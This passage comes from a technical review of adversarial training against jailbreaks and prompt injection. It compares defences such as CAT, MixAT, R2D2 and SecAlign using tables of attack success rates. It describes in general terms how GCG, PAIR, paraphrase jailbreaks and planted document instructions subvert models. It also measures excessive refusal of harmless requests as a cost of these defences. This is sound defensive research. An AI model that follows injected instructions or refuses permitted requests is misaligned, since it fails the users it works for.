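| Mistral-7B | CAT | 15.0% | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 10.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.53 |
| Gemma-2B | None | 5.0% | 70.0% | 27.5% | 5.76 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 0.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 4.64 |
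| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 10.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 4.58 |

The protection transferred well to GCG but unevenly to PAIR, which still succeeded on more than three-quarters of requests to the trained Mistral model. CAT also reduced the share of harmless imperative requests that Phi-3-mini answered, from 97.5% to 65%. With CAPO, the model answered 90%.

In a control experiment, the same kind of fine-tuning without perturbations left GCG's success rate almost unchanged, so the perturbations produced the gain in robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues would have needed a run with perturbations computed once on the original model to show that the perturbations had to come from the current weights.

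They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and propose using the embedding attack as a stand-in because it needs less compute. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a sample of four models would produce, so the correlation needs confirming. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the link between embedding perturbations and real prompts. However, models resist embedding attacks only when the perturbation's length is limited. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed that limit, the attack broke every model they tested.

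### Fixed paraphrases with fresh perturbations

*MixAT* (2025) combines the two kinds of training. Another language model first paraphrases the harmful request using one of 40 predefined persuasion strategies. The paraphrase does not depend on the weights of the model being trained, so it is decoupled. The method then adds an embedding perturbation optimised on the current weights. By default, half of the training batches use paraphrases and half use the original requests.

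The next table compares versions of Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. The fifth column counts a request if any of the tested attacks succeeded on it. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal. The two GCG columns come from a separate test of transfer.

| Training | Jailbreaks written by people | GCG from undefended Zephyr | GCG on own weights | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
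|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | not applicable | 75.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 45.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 0.0% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases only | 57.5% | 20.0% | 47.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 5.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

GCG prompts optimised on the defended model succeeded more often than transferred ones in every row, as in the image experiments. A developer who tested MixAT only with prompts from the undefended model would have measured a success rate of zero. Training on paraphrases alone gave the weakest protection against GCG and also failed against human jailbreaks, another kind of fixed prompt. It worked well against new paraphrases, which succeeded only 2.5% of the time.

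Paraphrases made without feedback from R2D2 succeeded against it on 65.0% of requests, while PAIR, a query attack that adapts to the target's answers, succeeded on 7.5%. Under the earlier test for gradient masking, it is a warning sign when an attack without feedback outperforms one with it. But PAIR's success rate against R2D2 was 48.0% in *HarmBench* and 60.0% in the main results of Xhonneux and colleagues, so this PAIR test was probably weak, and figures from different studies are not comparable.

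Adding some GCG prompts to MixAT's training lowered the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 15.0% to 7.5%, but training on one H200 GPU took 16 hours instead of two. The loss in usefulness is hard to estimate because three models trained with MixAT, differing only in random seed, answered between 62.8% and 88.4% of the XSTest requests. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, MixAT reduced the share answered from 98.8% to 47.2%.

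### A test that changes only the source of the examples

*MixAT* also comes closest here to a controlled test of coupling. A static version of the method generated all its adversarial examples with the original model instead of the model being trained. On Zephyr-7B, at least one attack then succeeded on 25% of requests, compared with 12.5% when the examples came from the model in training. On Llama3-8B, the corresponding shares were 52.5% and 25%. The paper concludes that generating examples during training is crucial.

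The difference is in the same direction as in the results for image classifiers, but the evidence is weak. With 40 requests, the difference on Zephyr is five requests against ten, which chance could easily produce. The difference on Llama3, ten against 21, is harder to attribute to chance. Results for moderately robust models were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the attacks on one CAT model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded ranged from 40% to 70%. Static examples may also be less varied than fresh ones, in which case the test changed both variety and coupling.

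Even if coupling explains the whole difference, the choice of attacks mattered more on Zephyr. Training only on perturbations coupled to the current weights, with the same short schedule, left 75% of requests open to at least one attack, compared with 25% for the static version, which was decoupled but included paraphrases.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, observe that adversarially trained models still fail when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense, neither of which requires optimising the request against a model. They attribute this to training sets that cover too few of the prompts people might write. To address it, they use a second language model to generate more varied prompts and combine these with embedding perturbations. They report substantially higher robustness than with earlier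 methods.

Adversarial training can sometimes protect against attacks that were not used in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on adversarial suffixes of one length protects against longer suffixes, whose length scales with the square of the training length. But *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether adversarial training of language models carries over to other attacks or model families.

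### SecAlign and fixed prompt injections

In prompt injection, the user's request is harmless, but a document or web page that the model reads for the user contains an attacker's instruction, and the model follows it. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trained models to ignore such instructions using only simple injections that were not optimised against any model. For 90% of the examples, they appended an instruction from one training sample to the data of another. For the rest, they also inserted a fake answer to make the first task seem finished. They made all the examples before training and state that these do not depend on the current weights, so the training is decoupled.

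Each example has a desirable answer y_w, which follows the user, and an undesirable answer y_l, which follows the injection. SecAlign minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under the original model, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer the desirable answer more strongly than the original did. An earlier defence, StruQ, trained on injections of the same kind but only made y_w more likely.

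Chen and colleagues ran tests with hand-written injections and with three attacks optimised on the defended model. The table gives the highest success rate in each group of attacks.

| Model | Training | Hand-written injections | Optimised injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | over 50% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | StruQ | close to 0% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SecAlign | 0% | 1% |
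| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | over 50% | 97% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | StruQ | close to 0% | 45% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | SecAlign | 0% | 8% |

As is usual with decoupled training, StruQ works well against fixed attacks but much less well against optimised ones. SecAlign nearly closes that gap without training on coupled examples. On a test of answers to ordinary requests, SecAlign did as well as the original model, while StruQ lowered Llama3's score by about 4.5 points.

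The two defences are equally decoupled, so the improvement must have another cause, most likely the loss. Chen and colleagues explain that a classifier has few possible answers, so making the right one more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. A language model has so many possible answers that making one more likely may hardly change the probability of the harmful one. The task may also suit fixed examples better than image classification does. Special markers separate the user's instruction from the data, and if a model learns to ignore any instruction in the data, that rule also covers injections it has never seen.

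Low success rates under three attacks do not prove such a rule. The main test used a single injected instruction, to print one particular word, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer began with that word. GCG's loss stayed high on the SecAlign model, which could mean either that the model is robust or that GCG searches it poorly. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes attacks designed to break fine-tuned defences of this type, so the SecAlign figures are best read as results for only the attacks in the table.

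Chen and colleagues have since used an improved version of SecAlign to train a model with 70 billion parameters, which they describe as more robust than existing industry solutions. Their comparison of SecAlign with StruQ doesn't vary coupling, and neither do the main comparisons for R2D2 and CAT. To measure the effect of coupling, a developer would have to train with SecAlign's loss on injections optimised against the model's current weights. Chen and colleagues ruled this out because attacks such as GCG would add hundreds of GPU hours to training.
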